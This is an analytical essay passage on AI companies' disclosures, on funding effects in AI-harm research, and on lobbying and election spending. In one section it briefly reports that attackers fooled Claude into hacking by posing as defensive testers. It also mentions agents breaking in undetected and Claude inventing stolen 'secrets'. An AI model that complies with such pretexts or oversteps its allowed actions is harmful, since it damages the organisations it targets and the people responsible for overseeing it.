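Outsiders know far more about Meta's internal research, because employees leaked it and plaintiffs obtained it in court. Most of it concerns Facebook and Instagram, where AI systems choose much of what people see. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, released thousands of pages, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Meta replied that the figure referred only to girls who already had body image issues, and that for 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who struggled with the problem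 more often said Instagram made it better than worse. Meta was right about which girls the figure covered, but the public could assess its reply only because Haugen had leaked the slide.

Another study came to light through a lawsuit by US school districts, in a brief that Reuters reported on in November 2025. In 2020 Meta and the survey company Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves with others less. Meta ended the project, telling staff that media coverage of the company had tainted the results. One employee worried that keeping quiet about the results would look like tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the plaintiffs of cherry-picking quotes.

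Meta's objection to the method is reasonable. People who give up Facebook know they have, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better. But Meta could have published the result with that caveat. The economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues did so in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), after paying people to stay off Facebook for four weeks and finding a small improvement in well-being. Meta's unpublished finding resembled one that was already public, so it is useful to the school districts mainly as evidence of what Meta knew.

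Lawyers quote the documents that help their clients, so a brief, like a leak, is selective. Once both sides have filed, a court record is more balanced than a leak because Meta can respond with other documents from its own files. The public may see little of the record before then, because judges often keep documents sealed. The prospect of discovery can also discourage companies from recording harms, as McGregor argues.

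In September 2025 two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had suppressed research on children in virtual reality. Sattizahn said a manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described strangers sexually propositioning his younger brother. Meta called the claims nonsense based on selectively leaked documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022.

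The clearest case concerns Meta's chatbots, because it rests on a company document rather than on competing accounts. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal rulebook that permitted the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistakes, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rulebook doesn't show how often the chatbots held such conversations.

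### Warning or advertisement

Some disclosures that make a product look dangerous also make it look powerful. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reported that hackers the company believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. According to the company, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack.

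US Senator Chris Murphy reacted by urgently calling for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was "being played by people who want regulatory capture" and that they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta had built its AI strategy around models that anyone could download, and he was about to leave to start his own AI company.

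LeCun had reason to doubt the study. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and samples of malicious code, that security companies normally release so that others can look for the same attackers. It also left unclear what the 80 to 90 percent was a percentage of. If it counts individual commands, an AI that sends several per second would send most of them even if people made every important decision. Anthropic also greatly exaggerated the attack's speed at first, mistakenly writing that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

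The report also includes details that an advertiser would probably have left out. The hackers fooled Claude by telling it it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented public information as a secret it had stolen.

LeCun's claim about the report's purpose has less support. The hackers had used a closed model, which Anthropic runs on its own computers. The report recommended better safeguards, sharing information about threats and more use of AI in defense, but did not call for limits on open models. However, Anthropic could catch the hackers only because it had the logs, and no company would have had such logs if the hackers had run a downloaded model themselves. Someone who wanted to restrict open models could use that as an argument.

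A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had answered a similar accusation from David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that the company was fear-mongering to capture regulators. Amodei wrote that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California safety law it supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. This answers the charge that Anthropic wants to crush small companies, but it doesn't fully answer LeCun, because the exemption doesn't cover Meta, which was the biggest American publisher of open models at the time. Anthropic said in its report that it kept building models that hackers could misuse because defenders need the same abilities, which may be right but also gives defenders a reason to buy Claude.

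A company might have published the espionage report either to warn people or to impress them. Admissions of failures that make a company's product look clumsy or its staff careless are better evidence of candor, because a company interested only in advertising would keep quiet about them. Few customers would choose a model because it files incomplete visa applications, and OpenAI gained no obvious sales from admitting that it had overlooked a break-in by its own agents. However, OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent once Hugging Face had gone public.

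Outside confirmation would be more useful, such as victims or government agencies saying whether Anthropic's account matched what they found, or other security companies reporting whether they had seen similar attacks. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that AI agents can carry out a complicated intrusion without a person directing each step. It involved newer models from another company, so it supports Anthropic's general warning but doesn't show that the 2025 campaign happened as described.

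Readers could also compare what a company says about impressive dangers with what it says about ordinary ones. If it publishes detailed reports on spies but no figures on how often its chatbot gives bad medical advice, they have reason to suspect that it chooses which dangers to report for their effect on readers. The comparison needs an outside list of what companies could disclose, so that the companies don't set the topics.

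### What companies disclose least

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. The fall partly reflects a harder test and a different group of companies. The researchers changed the questions, adding some about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and included companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time.

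Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power used to train their models, and how people use the models after release and the effects of that use. Secrecy about training data protects trade secrets and makes it harder for musicians and publishers to prove that a company copied their work. The undisclosed information on use and effects includes the denominators that incident databases and tests like CCDH's lack. OpenAI has disclosed some of this information in its figures on distressed users.

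Companies earn points on the index for disclosing information, whether or not it is true, so a company could score well with false figures. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and has no chatbot with hundreds of millions of users to report on.

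## Who funds research on AI harms and whether it changes the findings

Outside researchers could report some of what AI companies leave out, but many rely on the same companies for money, computing power or data. Others rely on a few wealthy donors. A funding effect is a tendency for studies to reach conclusions that favor the interested party that paid for them. Medical researchers have measured this effect far better than researchers in any field that studies AI.

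### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. It found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 60 percent of the other studies favored the product, about 76 percent of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favorable overall conclusions, and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

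The reviewers checked whether poor methods explained the gap and found that they did not. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. A company can run a trial well and still bias the result, for example by comparing its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. Medical Xpress (2017) reports that the reviewers listed ways a sponsor can sway a study, from framing the question to putting "spin" on the conclusions.

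Sponsored trials may also do better without any bias, if companies pay mainly to test drugs that already look promising and would do well whoever tested them. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship "leads to" favorable results, but a comparison of this kind can't prove causation. They also learned almost nothing about side effects. Only four papers compared sponsored and other studies on harms, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies might report favorable results on harms about a third less often than others or nearly three times as often.

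We can't apply these ratios to AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that the comparison works in medicine because most trial reports disclose their funding and trials in one area are often similar enough to pool. Papers on AI harms address very different questions, and many don't disclose their authors' ties. It is also harder to tell which result a sponsor wants. A drug company wants a trial to show that its drug works, but an AI company may gain from a finding that its model is dangerous, as LeCun suspected of Anthropic's espionage report.

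Funding can change a study's conclusions, or it can change which studies exist. A company-funded researcher might report less harm than an independent one studying the same question. Or both might report honestly, but the company pays for a hundred studies of one risk and none of another. Detecting an effect on conclusions requires several studies of one question by people with different funders. An effect on topics is much easier to detect because it mostly requires counting them, and most research on AI funding has counted either topics or financial ties.

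### Counting ties to technology companies

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, includes an early count of professors with such funding. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and recorded whether each had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 percent) had. The other 118 had too little information on their websites, so the true share of all 267 could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of those 118 had such funding, to 73 percent, if all of them did.

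Abdalla and Abdalla found that 19 of the 33 professors in their sample who had written at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI since 2015 had received funding from technology companies. That is 58 percent, the same share as among all the professors working on AI (48 of 83), so the figures don't suggest that companies were singling out their critics for funding. When past jobs, internships and student fellowships were included, 32 of the 33 had some tie. Abdalla and Abdalla did not check whether professors with ties reached less critical conclusions, and they said they could not show that companies meant to influence anyone. They did point out that Google accepts that funding can bias research, since it once questioned critical research because a rival, Oracle, funded the group behind it.

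Later studies counted papers instead of people. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, searched the acknowledgments of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 27.65 percent of papers on language processing had at least one author from industry.

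The most careful count of industry ties covers research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether Meta, Google, Microsoft or X had funded or employed any author, or whether any author had worked with those companies' staff, within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.

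| Study | What it counted | What made a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten AI conferences, 2018–2022 | Acknowledged company funding | 10% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language-processing papers, 2000–2024 | An author from industry | 28% |
| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | 295 social media papers | Recent funding, employment or collaboration of any author | 49% |
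| Abdalla and Abdalla | 149 professors with known funding | A grant or award at any time | 52% |

The shares differ mainly because the definitions do, so anyone who wants an alarming or reassuring number can choose a definition that produces it. The 49 percent also comes from relatively few people, since only 21 percent of authors had a tie but one such author is enough to count a whole paper.

Readers of the 295 papers could have identified a tie in only 20 percent of them. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared public records with the résumés of academics who had edited these papers, and found that the records captured just 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded them. The 10 percent from conference acknowledgments is therefore probably far too low. (The authors list ties of their own, including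 conference lodging that Google and Meta paid for and Microsoft's support for a research center where two of them work.)

Poor disclosure would also make any funding effect look smaller than it is. Suppose 80 percent of company-funded papers and 60 percent of independent papers favor the company. If a quarter of the papers that appear independent had undisclosed company funding, 65 percent of that group would favor the company, and the measured gap would be 15 points instead of 20.

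### Which risks get studied

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted their papers into five topics by the works they cited. Company ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments with false headlines, and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This difference matters for regulation because a company can add a warning label if careless users spread falsehoods, but may have to change its product if its ranking system spreads them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could not tell whether company money had redirected researchers or had gone to people who already preferred to study sharing, and they did not test whether findings within a topic differed by funder.

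Money can tilt a whole literature without changing anyone's mind. In an earlier essay, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose honest methods happen to suit it. In an invented example, 50 researchers use a method that finds harm in 20 percent of studies, and 50 use one that finds it in 60 percent. If each publishes one study, 40 percent of the literature reports harm. If a company then pays the first group enough to publish three studies each, the share falls to 30 percent:

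**(150 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.6) / 200 = 30 percent**

Someone who compared each researcher's work before and after the grant would find no change at all.

The essay gives one direct example of how funding might change findings. When Meta's researchers studied whether Facebook improved well-being, they treated results as significant if chance alone would produce them up to 10 percent of the time. Meta and academics later used a stricter standard in a joint study of the 2020 US election. People who left the platform voted for Trump 2.6 percent less, a result that chance would produce 1.5 percent of the time. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised this to 7.6 percent, and the researchers called the result not significant. It would have been significant under the standard used in the well-being study. However, correcting for many outcomes is good practice, and the election study was a different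 project, so this is weak evidence that Meta chose each standard for the result it would produce.

For AI itself, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) has the fullest count of research topics. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The researchers used an AI model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to risks that appear once people use a product, such as bad medical information or flattery. A paper with half its authors at a company counted as half a company paper.

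They report that only 4 percent of company papers dealt with these areas and conclude that companies "severely neglect" them. But the figure for universities was just 6 percent. Commercial incentives can explain at most the difference between the two, unless companies also set the universities' agenda. The pattern by topic is more revealing. Dividing their counts by each group's total output gives these rates:

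| Topic | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright and data sources | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote twice as often as universities about errors, which annoy paying customers, and a third as often about misinformation, which mostly hurts other people. One would expect this if commercial interests guided the choice of topics. But some of these differences are based on fewer than ten company papers, and companies and universities gave about equally little attention to persuasion and addiction, where companies perhaps have the most to hide.

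The keywords were also crude. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so the search could miss a paper about "patients" but would include one about speeding up hospital paperwork. Only 26 percent of the medical papers and 18 percent of the finance papers were about safety. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies publish many of their tests for persuasion and other risks, so their numbers are better evidence of what companies publish as research than of what they study.

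Funding may also affect which AI models outsiders can examine. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, matched the funders of 104,226 scientific papers with the AI models the papers used or cited. Publicly funded papers made more use of models that anyone can download. Papers whose authors had free cloud computing or model access from companies made less use of them. The authors stress that these are associations, and scientists who already wanted a closed model may have applied for credits to use it. Whatever the cause, a study of a closed model's faults is hard for others to repeat once the company has changed or withdrawn the model.

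### Donors who fear catastrophe

Philanthropy deserves the same scrutiny. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is probably the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic AI risks, such as people losing control of AI systems, and pays for research, fellowships and advocacy. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies.

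Critics argue that this money draws lawmakers' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms such as discrimination, and that it favors rules the leading laboratories can accept. The donors have had ties to those laboratories. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and its head joined OpenAI's board, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues blame the neglect of everyday harms on existential-risk ("x-risk") ideology as well as commercial incentives. They trace the idea's history but do not measure its influence separately from that of profit. Their own study had funding from three foundations, and they call for more research on the harms they find neglected.

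Supporters of the donors reply that nobody else was funding this work. Open Philanthropy says it looks for important problems that others neglect, so it would be expected to dominate the fields it enters. This is a good answer to the charge that it crowded out other work, at least for the early years. It has become less persuasive since governments began funding the field, as Britain did in 2023 with £100 million for a taskforce on AI safety. It also doesn't address the worry that funding affects what researchers conclude. A researcher who decides that the catastrophic risk is negligible may lose her next grant, and having only one large funder makes that problem worse.

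The donors' share of funding depends heavily on whether companies' own safety teams count. In a hypothetical example, if donors gave $150 million a year, $100 million of it from one foundation, and companies spent $350 million, that foundation would supply two-thirds of the charitable money but only a fifth of the total. Existing studies of funding can't separate the two sources, because Trišović and Sivaloganathan put Open Philanthropy in the same "private" category as Google and Nvidia. Some projects also get support from both. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt AI, received money from Microsoft, Open Philanthropy and the Sloan Foundation, and research credits from OpenAI.

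Some evidence counts against the strongest version of the critics' case. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviewed peer-reviewed papers on AI safety and found that they address a wide range of risks, not mainly existential ones. However, much donor-funded work appears in reports and blog posts, which such a review would miss. Donors have also funded research that produced unwelcome results. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Open Philanthropy supported, forecasters with strong records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, compared with 3 percent among specialists. The organizers published both figures. The donor still influenced which question was studied, since few other funders would have paid for that research.

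### Deskilling and addiction

Some risks may get little attention because no one with money has a reason to study them. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) make this argument about chatbot addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 concerned such threats to thinking and mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling. Companies' technical documents also contained little about either.

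The count of ten out of 18,000 partly reflects where and how Chalkidis and Søgaard looked. Their published list has three search terms for deskilling, "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", and the title of one study they cite, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, contains none of them. They could not check the conference results by hand, and they say they cared more about trends than precise counts. The conferences also mostly publish engineering. Finding out whether doctors lose skills requires testing doctors, and the study of this that they describe appeared in a medical journal.

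Their explanation for the gap is weaker than their evidence that it exists. They suggest five causes, including companies' incentives and industry's influence over academic research, and admit that the list is "heavily based on our perception". Some of the studies they cite fit this explanation poorly. OpenAI worked with the MIT Media Lab on a four-week study of nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which those who spent more time with it were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. Researchers at Microsoft and Anthropic helped write two of the cited studies on critical thinking and skills, and both reported unfavorable results. The companies with the most to lose therefore paid for some of the best-known evidence, though outsiders can't know what else they found and didn't publish.

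Teachers and doctors could benefit from research showing these harms, because they could use evidence of deskilling to argue for keeping people in charge of the work. But the users who lose skills are numerous and scattered, so Olson would not expect them to fund research.

Another suggested cause is that these harms are hard to see in their early stages, whereas anyone can spot a violent image. That can't be the whole explanation, because an AI system escaping human control was even harder to observe when donors began funding research on it, and a large literature still developed. A funder could test how much money matters by offering grants for long-term studies of skill loss and chatbot dependence, open to any method and any result. If many good proposals came in, a lack of money was probably holding the work back, and if few did, the difficulty of measuring these harms would be the more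 likely obstacle.

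## What interviews, public comments and political spending show

Findings about AI harms affect regulation only if lawmakers and officials hear about them and act. Researchers have looked for industry's influence at this stage by interviewing policy experts, coding news articles and extracting citations from public comments. The experts and articles describe companies as very influential, but businesses cite less evidence in their comments than most other groups do. These findings can both be true, because companies can also influence officials in private meetings, where they don't need to cite evidence.

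### What experts and journalists notice

Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in the US and Europe for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in US policy on general-purpose AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, and advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13. Academic capture, meaning influence through the universities and researchers that companies fund, came up in ten. Information management, such as withholding facts about a model or publicizing only its most flattering uses, came up in nine.

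Some of the experts described how companies steer attention toward certain harms. An AI ethics researcher said that the focus on AI that generates text and images allows police, military and surveillance uses to go ignored. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can always add to.

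Most of the experts who worried about capture feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, which is what one would look for under Stigler's theory. One of them, an economist, thought that regulatory barriers to new rivals hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had captured US policy. Carpenter's standard requires a definition of the public interest, and many interviewees would have had trouble applying it because the group named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

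The counts measure how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often it worked. Wei and colleagues found interviewees partly through referrals and did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Fifteen of the 17 interviews were with people from universities, research organizations, think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, many of which compete with companies for lawmakers' attention. The study also left out influence by anyone other than AI companies and their allies, so it cannot show whether record companies or professional bodies use the same methods.

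Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for industry influence. Using their own list of 27 "mechanisms" of capture, ranging from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, they found 249 instances. The articles came from two sets, one of which was a random draw of 25 from a collection the researchers had built over ten months of weekly discussions. They had deliberately filled that collection with stories about regulation and attempts to shape how people see it.

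The other 75 were Reuters articles. To find them, the researchers searched Google News for AI policy coverage around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They kept Reuters stories with words such as "OpenAI", "antitrust" or "summit" in the title, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, and sampled from the remaining 181. The two sets gave very different results:

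| | 25 articles from the researchers' collection | 75 sampled Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no mechanism | None | 15% |
| Articles mentioning lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles mentioning officials who move to industry or back | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with the argument that regulation stifles innovation | 24% | 13% |

Lobbying appears in ten of the 25 collected articles but only two of the 75 sampled ones. Neither figure shows how common lobbying is, because people who study capture save articles about it, and news agencies have little reason to report lobbyists' routine meetings.

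The coding also depended heavily on who did it. Two researchers read each article separately, and they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They agreed on at least one mechanism in another 44 and on none in the other 35. Exact matches are hard to reach with 27 categories and two or three mechanisms per article, but complete disagreement on about a third of the articles is worrying. For example, one researcher coded the French company Mistral's partnership with a German defense start-up as economic coercion of the government, and the other did not. The researchers settled such differences by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on. Another team using the same list could easily end up with a different total.

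Some of the 27 mechanisms would not count as capture under Carpenter's standard. One is a government repeating industry's arguments, which a minister may do out of a sincere belief that a rule would slow innovation. Another is disregarding existing laws, but a company can break copyright law without influencing a regulator. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, but they conclude that their findings show its "breadth and depth" and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. Foundations fund their laboratory to work on AI accountability, which gives it its own reasons to find the problem serious.

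### What commenters put in writing

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite comments and consider them. Wagner's theory of information capture holds that a wealthy company can use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material. Only one of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study mentioned anything similar in AI policy. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for information capture in the comments themselves.

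The researchers collected 2,664 comments from 40 dockets, the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information. The table for one of their statistical models lists only 26 dockets, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. They used an AI model to extract the citations from each comment and had 26,540 after cleaning and classifying them. More than half were to websites, about a fifth to research articles, and about a fifth to government documents.

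A simple count of citations per comment would be misleading. Longer comments contain more citations, some organizations comment on many dockets, and some dockets invite more technical answers than others. Tran and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of these factors contributes, to compare different types of commenters at the same length. It gives a ratio for each type, with businesses as the baseline. A business comment of average length would have about four citations, from which the other expected numbers follow:

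| Type of commenter | Citations compared with a business | Expected number in a comment of average length |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
| Civil society organizations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |

The differences among the last four types could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more than businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow information capture.

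The comparison does not fully support that conclusion, because Wagner was concerned about volume, and comparing comments of equal length removes much of the difference in volume. In the same regression, doubling a comment's length multiplies its expected citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a university's would contain about as many citations. Businesses also filed 709 of the comments, more than any other type of commenter. A direct test of Wagner's theory would compare the total pages each side filed on each docket.

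Citations are also a poor measure of technical information. A company can describe how its own model works, or report a test that nobody else could run, without citing anything. Companies can leave some of the documentation to their trade associations, which cited legal sources 3.3 times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues noticed this division of labor, but their main comparison counts the associations separately from the companies they represent.

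Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 (76 percent) because they were under two pages long. Individuals had written at least 8,327 of these short comments. The researchers also removed copies of letters from mass campaigns. These exclusions were reasonable for a study of citations, because earlier research had found that short comments rarely contain much substance and that mass campaigns rarely change rules.

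But many of the people who report being hurt by AI write short letters. The paper reproduces two nearly identical ones, from an animation artist and the owner of a small animation studio, who both say that AI companies took their work without consent and now compete with them for clients. Someone presumably wrote a template for both letters, so they also come from an organized interest. Their claims may still be true, and we can't learn from a study of citations whether officials took any notice of them.

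Of 779 commenters, 56 percent cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations. These were 13 civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. In the paper's table, 16 percent of the research articles that businesses cited were their own, compared with 40 percent for universities, although the paper's discussion says that businesses refer to their own research most often. Of the research by businesses that they cited themselves, 64 percent was in preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 percent for universities. An organization may be the only one to have studied a question, so self-citation is not necessarily a fault.

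Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", people who widen the range of options available to officials, because those groups cite many kinds of sources. But the study did not record what each comment argued or whether its sources all supported the same position. A campaign group can cite 50 sound studies that support its position and leave out 50 that don't, as the propagandist does in Weatherall and colleagues' model.

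Commenters can also supply evidence without influencing a decision. Many of the dockets have not produced a rule, so there is no final text to compare with the comments. Even a citation from the agency would be weak evidence of influence. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues describe, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments were not accompanied by any change to the binding text. Officials may cite a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it. An agency could cite ten studies supplied by a university and still adopt the wording requested by a company that cited none.

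### What lobbyists report

US law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and the issues they work on. Public Citizen, which campaigns for tighter regulation of companies, used these disclosures to count lobbyists working on AI in *Generative Influence* (2026). According to Sludge (2026), the report counted 3,570 in 2025, or 26 percent of all registered federal lobbyists, an increase of 168 percent since 2022. Public Citizen also reports that the number working on data centers grew by nearly 500 percent.

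Software and services companies had the most lobbyists of any sector, with 1,448 working for 200 clients, according to Public Citizen. It puts their share at 30 percent of the total, but 1,448 is 41 percent of the 3,570 lobbyists. The 30 percent is probably a share of a larger total that counts lobbyists once for each sector in which they have clients. The other sectors include health care, finance and media, so the total covers lobbyists for companies that buy AI or compete with it as well as companies that sell it. One lobbyist told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client". Her firm represents both Palantir and the recording industry's trade association.

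Public Citizen counted any lobbyist whose reports mentioned AI, data centers or autonomous vehicles, so a hospital lobbyist who raised AI once among 20 subjects counts as much as someone who works only on AI. Its earlier report, *Corporate Lobbyists From Every Industry Swarm Washington to Influence AI Regulations*, used a slightly different method and counted more than 3,400 AI lobbyists in 2023. Because the methods differ, the small gap between that figure and the 3,570 counted for 2025 doesn't show that growth almost stopped.

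Spending figures are also hard to interpret, because lobbying reports don't divide spending by issue. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists privacy, encryption and children's online safety among the other subjects Meta lobbied on early that year, so the totals don't show whether Meta spent more on AI than Anthropic did.

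The specialist AI companies spend less on lobbying than Google but are catching up quickly. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, while Google spent around $6.5 million, about as much as in earlier years, according to Financial Times figures cited in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* (2026). These sums are small for such large companies, but scattered groups such as rejected job applicants could not match them.

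One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. According to the count, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that top European Commission officials held in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, were with industry. This is better evidence of access than anything in the US reports, which don't list individual meetings. However, it doesn't show what anyone said or whether the officials agreed, and it leaves out meetings with junior staff, who often do the drafting.

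### Two networks and one primary

AI companies' leaders and investors also spent heavily on the US elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and related groups at over $180 million. The center wants stricter limits on political spending.

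The money went to two opposed networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws (preemption). Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of it went toward elections, as Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* for The Intercept. That condition has limited effect if Anthropic's gift frees other donors' money for campaigns.

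In the best-known race, the side that wanted more regulation outspent its opponents, so the head of a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety was wrong to tell the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

By The Intercept's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million, or 42 percent, to support or oppose Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a seat in Congress. Stan's figures for the race are somewhat higher, with about $15 million from Public First for Bores and more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. By either count, the networks spent roughly three times as much on this primary as OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

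Leading the Future had targeted Bores, and he lost in June even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as it did. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group did not replace Bores with an opponent of regulation. One race isn't enough to tell whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat or voters simply preferred Lasher. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

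Both networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Bot Mutiny, summarizing the same investigation, reports that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. Public records of who paid for what may therefore be incomplete.

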